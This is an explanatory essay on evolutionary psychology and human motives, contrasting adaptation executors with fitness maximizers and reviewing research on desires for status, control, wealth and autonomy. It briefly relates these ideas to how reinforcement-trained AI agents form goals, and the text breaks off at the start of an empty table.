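# Humans as adaptation executors who still pursue power and resources

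## Running adaptations and maximizing fitness

A central claim of evolutionary psychology, the study of the human mind as a product of natural selection, is that people do not aim to spread their genes. They want food, warmth, sex, company and the good opinion of others, whether or not these lead to more descendants. Yet across very different societies, people also work for wealth, status (respect and voluntary deference from others) and power (the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes through resources, position or influence over others). People therefore pursue means that are useful for almost any aim, without pursuing the one aim that their evolutionary history might suggest. This may be a peculiarity of human ancestry, or we may also expect it of other minds, including AI systems. To tell which, we first need to understand what it means to say that people run adaptations and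 do not maximize fitness.

### Adaptations and fitness

An adaptation is a trait that natural selection built because it helped ancestors reproduce. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides did much to set the terms of the discussion. For Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, a trait has to meet four conditions:

- it recurs from generation to generation, because genes and stable features of the environment together produce it in each individual;
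- its genetic basis became established in the species over evolutionary time;
- this happened because the trait interacted with some recurring feature of the ancestral environment, the "adaptive problem";
- the interaction spread those genes better than the alternatives of the time did, through the individual's own reproduction, that of relatives, or both.

A trait is an adaptation because it helped ancestors reproduce in the past. It remains one even if it now does harm, and a habit that ancestors lacked is not one even if it helps people reproduce today. Organisms also have by-products, which come along with an adaptation without contributing to it, and features that are there by chance.

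The last condition mentions relatives because a gene can spread when its bearer has children or helps kin, who are more likely than strangers to carry the same gene. Inclusive fitness counts both. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argue that organisms do not strive for inclusive fitness. Selection worked over many generations and left behind mechanisms that, together with the present environment, cause behaviour now. It cannot adjust a person's response to a particular situation as it arises. Tooby and Cosmides therefore describe individuals as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation executor runs its adaptations whether or not they still serve reproduction, whereas a fitness maximizer chooses whatever best spreads its genes in its present circumstances.

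Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Susan, who salts her eggs. Anyone who sees people as fitness maximizers will ask how the salt increases her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask which mechanisms for liking salt humans have, if any, and how these matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago.

An adaptation executor can be flexible, inventive and far-sighted. In one species of cleaner fish, an individual typically starts life as a female and turns into a male when it becomes the largest fish in its group. For Tooby and Cosmides, the adaptation is the conditional rule, which gives different results in different fish. They also accept that humans have adaptations for planning, which let people imagine future states of the world and compare courses of action against their goals. In their view, people judge their plans by more immediate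 goals than fitness, such as keeping warm or protecting an infant.

### The taste for sugar and fat

Taste is the usual example. Calories were often scarce for ancestral foragers, and ripe fruit and fatty meat were among the better sources. Individuals who found sweet and fatty food rewarding ate more of it and on average left more descendants, so the preference spread. People now inherit taste receptors connected to the brain's reward circuits. When sugar reaches the tongue, eating feels good, and the person looks for similar food next time. No step in this process measures how many calories the person needs or how many grandchildren they will have.

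A taste for sugar works well while sugar is rare. In a city full of cheap sweets, the same receptors respond to ice cream that holds more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral diet, and people eat so much that they damage their health. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) writes that the taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it does any good today, and that fast food may reveal more about the mechanisms of human appetite than hunter-gatherer cooking does.

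Saccharin is a clearer case because it tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Tooby and Cosmides group it with erotica and narcotics, products that reproduce a cue once associated with a gain in fitness without providing the gain. People who put saccharin in their coffee want the sweetness. They generally know that it contains no calories, and many buy it for that reason.

Tobacco shows how hard people will work to satisfy such a want. Symons cites Robert Bailey's fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked. Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back the same day for enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, even though material wealth was correlated with getting wives among Efe men.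 Tobacco had arrived too recently for selection to have adapted the Efe to it, and the drugs acted on brain mechanisms that existed for other reasons.

### The dispute over present behaviour

Many researchers who applied Darwin to human society in the 1970s and 1980s expected people to behave in ways that maximize their fitness. They measured whether particular customs increased the number of surviving children, and took a positive answer as an evolutionary explanation. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I* (1989), Tooby and Cosmides named the anthropologist William Irons and the biologist Richard Alexander among those who went directly from evolutionary theory to modern behavior, as if the question were whether people in Idaho are maximizing their inclusive fitness.

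Some researchers argued that because natural selection produced the capacity for culture, the behaviour of cultural animals should tend to enhance fitness. Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, credits versions of this argument to Irons and others and tests it on an imaginary species, the "snerdwump", which has a rudimentary form of culture. Rogers modelled the snerdwump's genetic and cultural evolution at the same time and found that the argument's premises failed there. A model of an invented species cannot show how humans behave, but this one does show that the premises are not generally true of culture or evolution.

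Paul Turke, another anthropologist on this side, tried to reconcile the camps in 1990. According to his critics, he argued that counting offspring is a way to discover adaptations, and that consciousness, understood as the ability to imagine how social scenarios would play out, lets people keep behaving in ways that come close to maximizing fitness, even under new conditions.

Symons replied that offspring counts are the wrong evidence. The lens of the eye is plainly an adaptation for focusing light, and comparing the family sizes of people with good and bad lenses would add nothing. People who step out of the way of trucks probably leave more children than people who don't, but that difference doesn't explain how vision works. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon had found that among the Yanomamo of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children than other men of the same age. Turke took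 this as support for an adaptation to seek a reputation for fierceness. Symons answered that many different psychologies could produce the same correlation, including a general tendency to strive for whatever one's culture admires.

The second part of the reply is that a pure fitness maximizer would have no way to decide what to do. Symons, borrowing an analogy from Turke, compares it to a chess program whose only rule is "win", which selects no moves. Tooby and Cosmides argue that every decision rule depends on cues, and that a cue is useful only where it reliably goes with some outcome. Their example is incest avoidance. For most of human history, children who grew up together were usually siblings, so a mechanism that dampens sexual interest in childhood companions prevented inbreeding. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups, so the cue no longer indicated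 kinship. As adults they still showed little sexual interest in each other, even though they could have had healthy children together. A rule that maximized fitness in all possible environments could not rely on any cue, because every cue is misleading in some environment, and without cues the rule could only choose at random.

This argument is sound, but it rules out only a creature that could maximize its fitness in every conceivable world. A creature might still learn enough about its actual surroundings to spread its genes well in most of them. The 1992 chapter's further claim, that the goal of maximizing fitness is probably impossible to build into any computational system, seems too strong, because a person who understands heredity could decide to have as many descendants as possible and do fairly well at it. It is safer to say that selection did not give people this goal and that hardly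 anyone adopts it.

Alexander defended the other side more carefully than the remark about Idaho suggests. *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (Alexander, 1990) argues that selection acts on mechanisms only through the behaviour they produce, so research has to begin with behaviour. Alexander also doubts that the human environment has changed as much as people suppose, because the part that mattered most for the evolution of the mind was other people. Alexander does not claim that anyone consciously seeks reproductive success. The goals people pursue may lie several steps away from it, because status may go with power, power with wealth, and wealth with access to what reproduction requires.

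The two camps are closer on this point than their tone suggests, since both expect people to want status. Tooby and Cosmides approvingly quote Irons's remark that evolution produced a conscious striving for "intermediate goals", such as a good diet, and Symons lists status-seeking among the basic adaptations of human social life. The camps disagree about what happens once status stops leading to children. If people maximize fitness, their desire for status should weaken or move to something else, whereas if they execute adaptations, it should continue for as long as the old cues are present.

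### Birth rates and sperm donors

Family size offers a fairly direct test of whether people maximize fitness. Birth rates have fallen as societies grew richer, although a fitness maximizer with more resources should raise more children. Tooby and Cosmides point to demographic research showing that prosperous people in industrial nations have far fewer children than they could, and fewer than many poorer families in the same countries. They contrast these people with the Hutterites, a communal Christian group in North America who averaged more than ten children per family for years. The Hutterites' neighbours did not copy them. Symons observes that ignorance cannot explain this, since everyone knows of couples with ordinary means and very large families.

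A defender of fitness maximizing can answer that parents with small families invest more in each child and end up with more grandchildren. That may well have been true where many children died young, but it is hard to believe where nearly all survive and where poor and middle-class parents raise large numbers of healthy children. Turke and the anthropologist Patricia Draper offered a more interesting explanation, which Tooby and Cosmides call promising. Women may judge whether they can support another child partly by the size of the family network around them, which was a good guide in the Pleistocene. A well-paid woman who lives far from her relatives would then feel less able to support another child than a woman with little money and many relatives nearby. If this is right, low fertility in rich countries results from an old mechanism responding to a cue whose meaning has changed, as on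 the kibbutz.

Human population growth is weak evidence that any particular evolved mechanism still serves reproduction. The population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, but Tooby and Cosmides attribute nearly all of this growth to better food production and public health. Gains that large would hide the effects of many other mechanisms that had stopped serving reproduction.

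Sperm banks are a more extreme test. They offer a man dozens of biological children for almost no time or money, and other people raise them. Men who maximized fitness would queue and pay to donate, but in practice clinics pay the donors. Press reports collected in the essay *Ethical sperm donation* include an estimate from Cryos, a Danish sperm bank, that its average donor will have 25 children and some donors more than a hundred. The essay describes even 30,000 to 60,000 active donors as unlikely, though this is a judgement and not a count. It also relays an account of men who were shocked to learn that they had fathered more than 200 children. Banks turn applicants away and some countries limit the number of families per donor, so the number of donors is only a rough measure of how many men want to donate. Still, most men never look into donating, even though it could give them more children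 than most kings had.

Tooby and Cosmides also extend the argument, more speculatively, to political power. Leaders of modern states have rarely lacked the means to raise children, and trade could bring their countries more than conquest does. Yet they still start costly wars, and often lose them. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that elites tend to see contests over fixed resources even where none exist, because such contests were common in poor foraging economies. They do not test this idea, and wars have many other causes. But it illustrates the executor view's prediction that powerful people can keep struggling for resources long after this has stopped helping them have more children.

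### One system, two descriptions

One objection to contrasting adaptation execution with fitness maximization is that it confuses two levels of explanation. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, only executed instructions. It also pursued wins, and an opponent who assumed so would predict its moves better than one who tried to trace the code. Its instructions explain how it produced its moves, while the goal of winning explains why it played as it did. On this view, organisms maximize their expected fitness by executing adaptations. They do so imperfectly, with limited computing power and expectations that formed in other surroundings, but Deep Blue also scored positions by an approximate formula and sometimes lost.

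Much of this is correct. "How" and "why" explanations are compatible, and Tooby and Cosmides themselves explain the taste for sugar by its past effect on reproduction. The problem is the word "expectations". An agent that pursues a target on the basis of a false belief changes course once it learns the truth, as a traveller on the wrong road to the station turns round when someone points out the mistake. But couples who use contraception already know that it reduces their number of descendants, and they use it for that reason. One can still say that some part of the brain "expects" sex to lead to children, but if nothing the person learns ever changes this expectation, the word just means a fixed response.

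One can also keep describing people as maximizers by replacing fitness with another quantity, such as pleasure or something more complicated. With enough freedom in choosing the quantity, any behaviour can be described as maximizing something, so the description no longer predicts anything.

Despite the objection, we can still expect an executor of good adaptations and a maximizer of fitness to behave differently in new environments. In surroundings like the ancestral ones, they would act much the same, and an observer might never tell them apart. They behave differently in a world with saccharin, contraceptives and sperm banks. The same test applies to the chess program Deep Blue. Suppose the organizers announced that from now on the player who gets checkmated wins. Deep Blue would go on guarding its king, because its formula for scoring positions would stay the same. A player who wanted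 to win under whatever rules were in force would try to get checkmated. The contrast is a matter of degree, since systems differ in how wide a range of changes they can face and still reach the same goal, and for humans that range is rather narrow when the goal is fitness.

### Goals, heuristics and trained agents

A heuristic is a learned or inherited rule that works in the situations that shaped it and doesn't require computing what is best overall. "Eat what tastes sweet" is an inherited heuristic, and a commuter's habit of leaving early when it rains is a learned one. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to get something else. Bus fare is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone.

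The terms "final" and "instrumental" describe an individual's motives, which often differ from the evolutionary history behind them. Sweetness is a final goal for a person eating cake, even though the taste for it evolved because it led our ancestors to calories, and so to more descendants. Status and wealth may also have become final goals, since selection can favour wanting a means directly when the end is too distant to observe. Or people may want them instrumentally, having worked out that money and position help with most plans. This second possibility is close to the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. The two motives often look alike from outside, but they differ once the end is secure or an easier means appears. For example, someone who wanted money only for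 a house can stop pursuing it when the house is paid for.

The same questions arise for trained agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps and whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Most begin as a language model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. In the first phase of training, an algorithm compares these predictions with the actual next word or fragment across an enormous body of text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more probable. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, by issuing commands and reading the results. An automatic test, a human judge or another model scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers again to make the kinds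 of action that led to high scores more likely. The score plays roughly the role of fitness in natural selection, because it determines which tendencies grow stronger. The procedure does not require the agent to represent the score or want it, and an agent that scores well may be running heuristics that happened to earn high scores on its training tasks.

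## What people seek when they seek power, and how much of it they want

People who seem to be seeking power may want different things. Some want respect, some want money or command over other people, and some only want to avoid taking orders. These goods often come together, because rich people can hire staff and respected people tend to win promotion. An observer therefore can't tell which of them someone wants just by watching that person work for a promotion. Estimates of how strong the human drive for power is, and how widely people share it, depend on which desire one measures.

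### Status, control, wealth and autonomy

According to *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015), people give status to someone who seems able and willing to help them reach their own goals. For example, a student who has to give a speech treats a good speaker with respect, which makes the speaker more willing to help. Because people go by appearances, a confident person with little skill can win status too. Status also depends on the group, so a woman may have a lot of it at work and little in her family. It doesn't require money. In a university research group that Shepard described in 1954, status depended largely on technical skill and was unrelated to income.

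Control over others is the ability to make people comply, or to decide what happens to them, by holding resources they need or by punishing them. Psychologists and economists often use "power" to mean only this, which is narrower than the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Control differs from status because people defer to someone with status voluntarily. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who got the job through nepotism. The staff follow instructions, but they don't respect the person who gives them.

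People can reach high rank through dominance, which means being feared, or through prestige, which means being admired for skill or generosity. Prestige is close to what Anderson and colleagues mean by status, and it can come without any control over others. For example, former colleagues may still consult a retired surgeon who cannot give them orders. A school bully may use intimidation to get the best seat on the bus without money, office or anyone's respect, and staff can fear a violent boss while despising him. The supervisor with the helpful uncle may frighten nobody, since a say over wages and shifts is enough to give a person power.

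Someone who inherits a fortune and tells nobody has wealth but no status or command over anyone. Even a well-known fortune brings status mainly among poorer people, because someone equally rich has no reason to defer to its owner.

Autonomy is freedom from other people's control. A smallholder who owns the land, grows most of the family's food and employs nobody may have plenty of autonomy but little money and no control over others. A government minister directs thousands of officials but spends most of the day on scheduled commitments and the demands of party leaders and voters. Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017), in *Does influence beget autonomy?*, call influence over others "social power" and autonomy "personal power", and ask how far the two go together.

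### The case for a universal desire for status

Anderson and colleagues reviewed research from psychology, sociology, anthropology, economics and public health to find out whether the desire for status is a fundamental motive or merely a preference. They took four criteria from earlier theories of motivation:

- Success or failure in reaching the goal affects long-term well-being and health, and not only passing moods.
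- The motive leads to many kinds of goal-directed behaviour in many settings, and it shapes attention and emotion as well as action.
- People want the thing for its own sake. A child's wish for ice cream fails here, because it derives from hunger.
- The motive appears across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, although its strength may vary.

In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people whom others respected and admired more also reported greater well-being. The average standardized coefficient was 0.45, which is fairly strong for research of this kind. When business students graduated and moved from a group of classmates to one of colleagues, their well-being rose or fell with their status. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, those who felt respected were happier in every region.

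People also work hard to get and keep status. In laboratory games, they give more to a common fund when others can see their contribution. Seven in ten of 1,500 office workers said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title, and file clerks liked the title "data storage specialist". People react strongly to threats to their status. A review of 208 studies found that tasks raised cortisol, a stress hormone, more than three times as much when other people could judge the participant as when they could not. Research on killings between men in Detroit found that the typical quarrel began over something as small as access to a pool table.

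On the third criterion, the main rival explanation is that people seek status to be liked. Anderson and colleagues found that status still predicted well-being and self-esteem in studies that controlled for how accepted people felt. People also protect their status in ways that may make them less liked. For instance, they avoid asking for help, although asking can make the helper like them more.

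Anderson and colleagues conclude that the desire for status meets all four criteria, though they concede that cross-cultural research is scarce. The behavioural evidence is strong enough to support the claim that concern with status is widespread.

The largest survey, however, asked people whether others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something, and a person can want respect without wanting to outrank anyone. When researchers asked directly about rank, 88% of participants in a laboratory group wanted first or second place, but only 55% wanted to be at or near the top of their real-life groups. People tended to choose a lower rank when they believed the group expected it of them.

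The review's test of the third criterion is also narrower than the criterion. Status brings influence, privileges and access to scarce goods, but the review compares the desire for status only with the need to belong. The comparison shows that status is more than a way to be liked, but it doesn't show whether people would still want status if it brought no other benefits.

Having status does not seem to satisfy the desire for it. In one experiment, participants told that their whole industry held them in high regard cared more than others about whether their negotiating partner showed them respect. Status is also relative, so a group cannot give everyone more of it.

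### Why the finding does not extend to control or money

Anderson and colleagues left out studies of dominance and of control over others, so their conclusion doesn't cover either. They add that psychologists mostly treat the desire for control as a trait that varies, with some people wanting control and others actively avoiding it. This is puzzling, because control brings many of the same benefits as status. They suggest that people may admire those who earn respect more than those who impose their will. Control may also be less secure, because subordinates can band together to remove a boss they dislike, whereas they give respect willingly. Both explanations are plausible, but the review does not test them.

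Within a country, income is only weakly related to well-being. But studies in England, Denmark and the United States found that people were more satisfied when they earned more than others in their area. Anderson and colleagues interpret this as an effect of status, with money helping when it raises people above their neighbours. This would also explain why average happiness often fails to rise as a country grows richer, since the neighbours' incomes rise too.

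### How people earn status

*Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) tests three theories of how people gain status. In competence theories, groups give status to members who benefit them. In conflict theories, people yield it to those who can hurt them. In dual-pathway theories, prestige and dominance are separate routes to status, and either is enough.

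The data came from 2,751 people in 14 countries, who had rated how 240 traits, acts and events would affect a man's or a woman's status among peers. The items included physical strength, charity work, unreliability and nastiness to others. A separate sample of 515 Americans judged what each item revealed about a person's ability and willingness to benefit others and to harm them.

Taken separately, each of the four judgements was associated with higher status. But they overlap, because a strong fighter can also defend the group. Durkee and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each while holding the other three constant. Ability and willingness to provide benefits then clearly predicted status for both sexes, with coefficients between 0.28 and 0.60. Ability to do harm predicted it only weakly for men (0.11) and not reliably for women. Willingness to do harm did not reliably predict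 status for either sex.

Strength and aggression seem to earn respect mainly where they serve the group. The study is limited because only Americans judged what the traits implied and all the ratings concern respect. A warlord who collects taxes at gunpoint can do without esteem, so the findings do not show that fear fails as a means of control. They do suggest that someone who wants status has to offer other people something, which someone who wants only obedience may not need to do.

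### Influence over others or freedom from them

Being in charge usually brings both influence over others and freedom from their orders. Economists have built games that separate these motives.

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, had one player in each pair bid for the right to make a choice that set the payoffs of both. From round to round, they varied how much control this right gave the bidder over each player's payoff and how much it protected the bidder from the partner's choices. Players might also bid high to reduce uncertainty, so a separate game measured their attitudes to risk. On average, players valued the right to decide above what it could earn them, by about 20% of the stakes. A dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77% of participants, depending on the treatment and the statistical model. The evidence that people enjoyed power over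 their partner was weak.

Experiments in France and Japan by Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, also found that people value control beyond its material results. But self-reliance was the only significant motive, while the desires for independence from others and for power were not significant. The two studies' results differ on which form of autonomy people value, but power over others was not the main attraction in either.

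In psychological studies in Europe, the United States and India, people who experienced a powerful position as a source of autonomy wanted power more, while experiencing it as influence over others did not have this effect. Gaining autonomy also reduced the desire for power, but gaining influence did not. *Power and Choice* (Inesi et al., 2011) proposed that power over others and freedom of choice both supply a sense of personal control, so people who lack one should want the other more. If this is right, many people who seek power would stop once they felt secure from interference. How much power they need to feel secure depends on their surroundings, and a ruler with armed rivals may never feel secure.

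People do show a taste for controlling others in games where they have no stake of their own. In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) ran such an experiment online with 1,800 people in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. Each participant first made ten choices about how to divide points between two strangers, none of which affected the participant's own pay. Each choice was between giving both strangers 2,000 points and giving one stranger 3,000 and the other an amount that varied. The researchers adjusted that amount to find two divisions between which the participant was indifferent.

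The participant then faced the same pair of divisions with two new strangers, and could choose between them or leave the choice to someone else. The participant was indifferent between the results and chose in private, so neither the outcome nor a wish to impress was a reason to pay for the decision. Among the 1,514 people whose point of indifference the researchers could identify, 41.4% paid to make the decision themselves, giving up 8.2% of their endowment on average. Another 39.8% would pay nothing, and 18.8% gave up money to avoid deciding. Those who paid more tended to put less weight on equality and to view authoritarian government more favourably.

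Pikulina and Tergiman (2017), in *Preferences for Power*, found a similar result with a different method. Their players could accept $12.30 each for themselves and a partner, or give up some of their own money to set the partner's pay anywhere from nothing to $16.30. Later the players could buy the same division as a fixed package, with no say over the amounts. Someone who cared about the partner's pay should buy it both times. About 28% of players paid only when they could set the amount, and about 36% showed some taste for power when those who also cared about the result were included. Almost no one paid for power alone when a charity replaced the partner, or when a computer picked the partner's pay at random. Those who paid for power seem to have wanted control over another person's pay rather than just more options.

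These results are compatible with those from the games in which power hardly mattered. A player whose own money is at stake has a strong reason to keep control of it, which can hide a weaker desire to control others. The average desire for power can also be close to zero when some people like power, some dislike it and many don't care. The sums were small, though, and someone who gives up a dollar to set a stranger's pay may not want to run a company or a country.

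### How much money people want

Economists commonly assume that human wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022) tested this by asking 7,860 people to choose the prize in a hypothetical lottery, based on how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life" (*Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*). In 86% of the countries, most people chose 10 million US dollars or less, and in some countries most chose a million or less. Between 8% and 39%, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get.

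Those with unlimited wants tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries that accept large differences in power and put the group before the individual. *Who wants to be a billionaire?*, the University of Exeter's summary of the research, names Indonesia as the country with the most such people. China was an exception, with few of them despite a broadly similar culture. A country's level of economic development made no difference.

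Most people apparently pictured a good life and chose a sum that would pay for it, which would explain the modest answers. Someone who wanted as much money as possible for whatever aims might come up should have chosen the largest prize, because a larger prize costs nothing extra in an imaginary lottery and the winner could give away whatever was left over.

The answers may have other explanations. Some people may have wanted to seem modest, and others may have expected a huge fortune to bring envy, begging relatives and danger. Few people can picture the difference between a hundred million dollars and ten billion. The wording also directs attention to private life, and asking how much money people would like to control in order to change the world might get larger answers. Stated wishes are weaker evidence than the behaviour of people who come into money, such as lottery winners. Even a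 million dollars is more than most people will ever own, so someone who wants no more than that can still spend a whole working life trying to get richer.

People might also name a limit now and raise it once they reach it. Bain and Bongiorno (2024) examined this in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, using 16 years of American survey data from 11,865 people. Earlier work had used selected parts of the same data to argue that new wants always replace satisfied ones. In the full data, about a third of people reported no unfulfilled economic wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. This counts against the idea that everyone's wants keep pace with their income, but it does not show that a person's wants stay fixed as they get richer.

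*Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an article from CUSP, a British research centre on sustainable prosperity, describes the resistance the researchers met. The main objection was that insatiable wants are a founding principle of economics, so only very strong evidence could overturn it. The researchers replied that editors and reviewers had not produced the evidence for the principle when asked. They have the stronger argument on whether everyone's wants are insatiable, since even a modest survey can refute a claim about everybody.

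### Foragers who restrain would-be leaders

Some hunter-gatherer societies have no chiefs and little difference in wealth, but their members often work hard to keep one another equal. Their equality therefore doesn't show that people can live without much desire for power.

The anthropologist Richard Lee lived among the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, who now prefer the name Ju/'hoansi. In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari*, Lee (1969) describes buying them a 1,200-pound ox for Christmas. For days, visitors kept telling him that the ox was a bag of bones and that the feast would end in hunger or fighting. When the butchers cut it open, they found fat about two inches thick, and everyone except Lee collapsed with laughter.

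Lee learned that the !Kung treat their own hunters the same way. A man who has killed a large animal must sit down quietly and, when asked, say he saw only something tiny. The people who come to carry the meat complain that he has dragged them out for nothing, and he has to agree with them. A hunter named Tomazo explained that a young man who kills much meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of others as his servants, so the others insult his meat to "cool his heart and make him gentle". Lee was an obvious target because he was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles.

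The anthropologist Christopher Boehm built a general theory on such cases. He drew on work by Lee and by James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, for the view that these people keep themselves equal on purpose. In a passage in the P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality*, Boehm argues that hierarchy only seems to be absent, because the followers dominate their leaders, an arrangement he calls a "reverse dominance hierarchy". A review of his book *Hierarchy in the Forest* in American Scientist lists the methods followers use, from ridicule and criticism to ostracism and even execution.

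Boehm argues that people in egalitarian groups still have a strong desire for power, which others hold in check. Teaching notes from SIUE, a university in Illinois, sum up the underlying rule: dominate if you can, but above all avoid being dominated. The notes also describe the historical pattern that the theory should explain, in which apes show a good deal of despotism, nomadic foragers little, and most settled farming societies a lot again. The return of despotism among farmers is easier to understand if foragers had only suppressed the desire to dominate, rather than lost it, because it could then return wherever the group's control over ambitious members weakened.

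Foragers' sanctions, such as mocking successful hunters, show more directly that ordinary members dislike being ruled, since they take trouble, and sometimes run risks, to prevent it. The sanctions do not show that most foragers want to rule, just as laws against murder do not show that most citizens would otherwise kill. A few ambitious men in each generation would be reason enough for such a custom. A few people who want to rule are also enough to produce rulers in a farming society, if the rest can no longer stop them or leave.

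Work on the Hadza also suggests that equality need not come from a love of fairness. *The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues, 2025) found that Hadza participants objected to inequality mainly when they had less themselves. *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, a review by Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), argues more generally that people's concern for their own status, resources and autonomy helps to keep such societies relatively equal. People demand a share of what others have, belittle those who boast, and move away. They also seek status in a way the group accepts, by building reputations for generosity. The review found some inequality in even the most egalitarian groups, according to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought*.

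The sanctions also make the desire for power harder to measure, because how much power people seek depends on what they expect others to tolerate as well as on what they want. People who expect mockery or worse may never try to lead, and may not admit to themselves that they would like to. The participants who chose a lower rank because their group expected it may be a mild modern example of this.

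### How common each desire is

The most nearly universal desires are to be respected, or at least not treated with contempt, and to be free from other people's control. The evidence for a desire for respect is broader, with surveys in more than a hundred countries and experiments on how people react to losing it. The evidence for a desire for autonomy comes from fewer places, and researchers disagree about the exact motive, but people show this desire both in laboratory games and in forager groups without chiefs.

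The desires for high rank and for wealth are common but limited. Roughly half of people want to be near the top of their groups, and many will settle for less if the group expects it. Most people want more money but can name a sum that would be enough. Rank has no equivalent, because its value depends on where others stand, and those who have it seem to guard it more closely.

Only a minority of people want unlimited wealth, and only a minority will pay to control others when it brings them nothing else. These may be different people, although those who want unlimited wealth also tend to value power. Few researchers, if any, think that humans in general need to rule by fear. But people who value power may have more influence than their numbers suggest because, as Pikulina and Tergiman point out, they are more likely to seek and reach positions of authority. Anyone who judges human ambition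 by rulers and executives will therefore tend to overestimate how much power most people want.

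## Why natural selection would make people want means for their own sake

Status brings allies, partners and protection, and people may want it only for these benefits. If they also want it for its own sake, natural selection has presumably shaped them that way, but the reason is not obvious. Natural selection could have given people a single desire, for descendants, and left them to work out that they need food, friends and a good reputation. Economists who study the origins of preferences have tried to explain why this did not happen.

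### Inherited desires and local knowledge

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, treats the question as a principal-agent problem, a comparison that comes from the economist Kenneth Binmore. In the usual version, the owner of a firm (the principal) designs a contract for a manager (the agent) who knows more than the owner about the daily business. In this metaphor, natural selection is the owner and the individual is the manager, although selection has no actual knowledge or plans.

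The inherited taste for fatty food reflects an advantage that nobody could have discovered reliably in one lifetime. But a hunter cannot inherit knowledge of where the game is this week, because such facts change too fast for selection to track. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, argue that it is therefore best for individuals to have partial control, inheriting their desires and using local knowledge to satisfy them.

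Desires are also simpler than a fixed response to every choice. Suppose a person may have to choose between any two of 100 foods. Fixed responses would require a rule for each of the 4,950 possible pairs, whereas 100 likings, one for each food, would settle every choice. Robson shows that with enough options the second method takes less brainpower overall, even if comparing the likings takes some extra.

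This explains why people have desires at all. It does not yet explain why they desire food and friends and not only descendants.

### When it helps to want the act itself

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) address this question in *Information, evolution and utility* with a model of a single decision. An agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. It lives long enough to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and probability q if it rejects. Both probabilities vary between occasions, because food may be close by or a rival may be guarding it. The agent does best to accept whenever p is greater than q.

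The agent cannot see p and q, however, so it estimates each from a noisy signal. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that it has to use the same estimation rule for every signal, although some are more reliable than others.

Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. Accepting may also give it a satisfaction of size y, whether or not success follows. The agent therefore accepts when

y + estimated p − estimated q > 0.

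If y is zero, the agent eats only because it believes eating will help it survive. If y is positive, the agent also likes eating. Samuelson and Swinkels look for the y that gives the agent the best chance of success, since agents with that y would come to dominate the population.

The best value of y depends on the cases where the agent's estimates of p and q are equal, so that it would be undecided without any liking for the act. If the true probabilities are also equal on average in those cases, the best y is zero, and any liking for the act would make the agent's choices worse. If accepting is really the better choice in those cases, the best y is positive and just large enough to make the agent undecided when the two options are in fact equally good.

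In one of their examples, the agent knows p exactly, and p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Rejecting has a fixed one-in-three chance of success, but the agent's signal about that chance is uninformative and can take any value from 0 to 1. If the agent trusts this signal, p averages one half when the options look equal, so accepting is better by one sixth. The best y is one third.

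Samuelson and Swinkels show that correcting the agent's beliefs alone is not enough if it faces many situations of this kind, because even the best single rule for reading signals leaves y useful in nearly all of them. They also argue that beliefs are much harder for selection to improve than desires. Some people like carrots slightly more than others do, and selection can favour the ones whose liking works out best. Building a brain that already knows about vitamin A and its effects on health would take far more trial and error. They suspect that even a summary of what scientists know about nutrition, which would run to thousands of pages, would guide people less well than their tastes do.

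### An alliance worth ten units

According to this model, a built-in want reflects how far the agent misjudges a thing's value, not how valuable the thing is. Samuelson and Swinkels note that people need no built-in desire for courtship if they like sex and know that courting leads to it. Likewise, people who want what status brings, and can see that status brings it, don't need to want status for its own sake.

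Suppose an alliance with a neighbouring family adds 10 units to a person's fitness, through help in quarrels, food in bad years and marriages for the children. The person foresees only the help in the next quarrel, which is worth 2 units. A built-in desire for alliances, equivalent to 8 units, would make up the difference. Gifts and visits also reduce fitness, so the alliance is a good choice if they reduce it by 5 units but not if they reduce it by 14.

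| Value foreseen | Built-in want | Total value to the person | Choice at a cost of 5 | Choice at a cost of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
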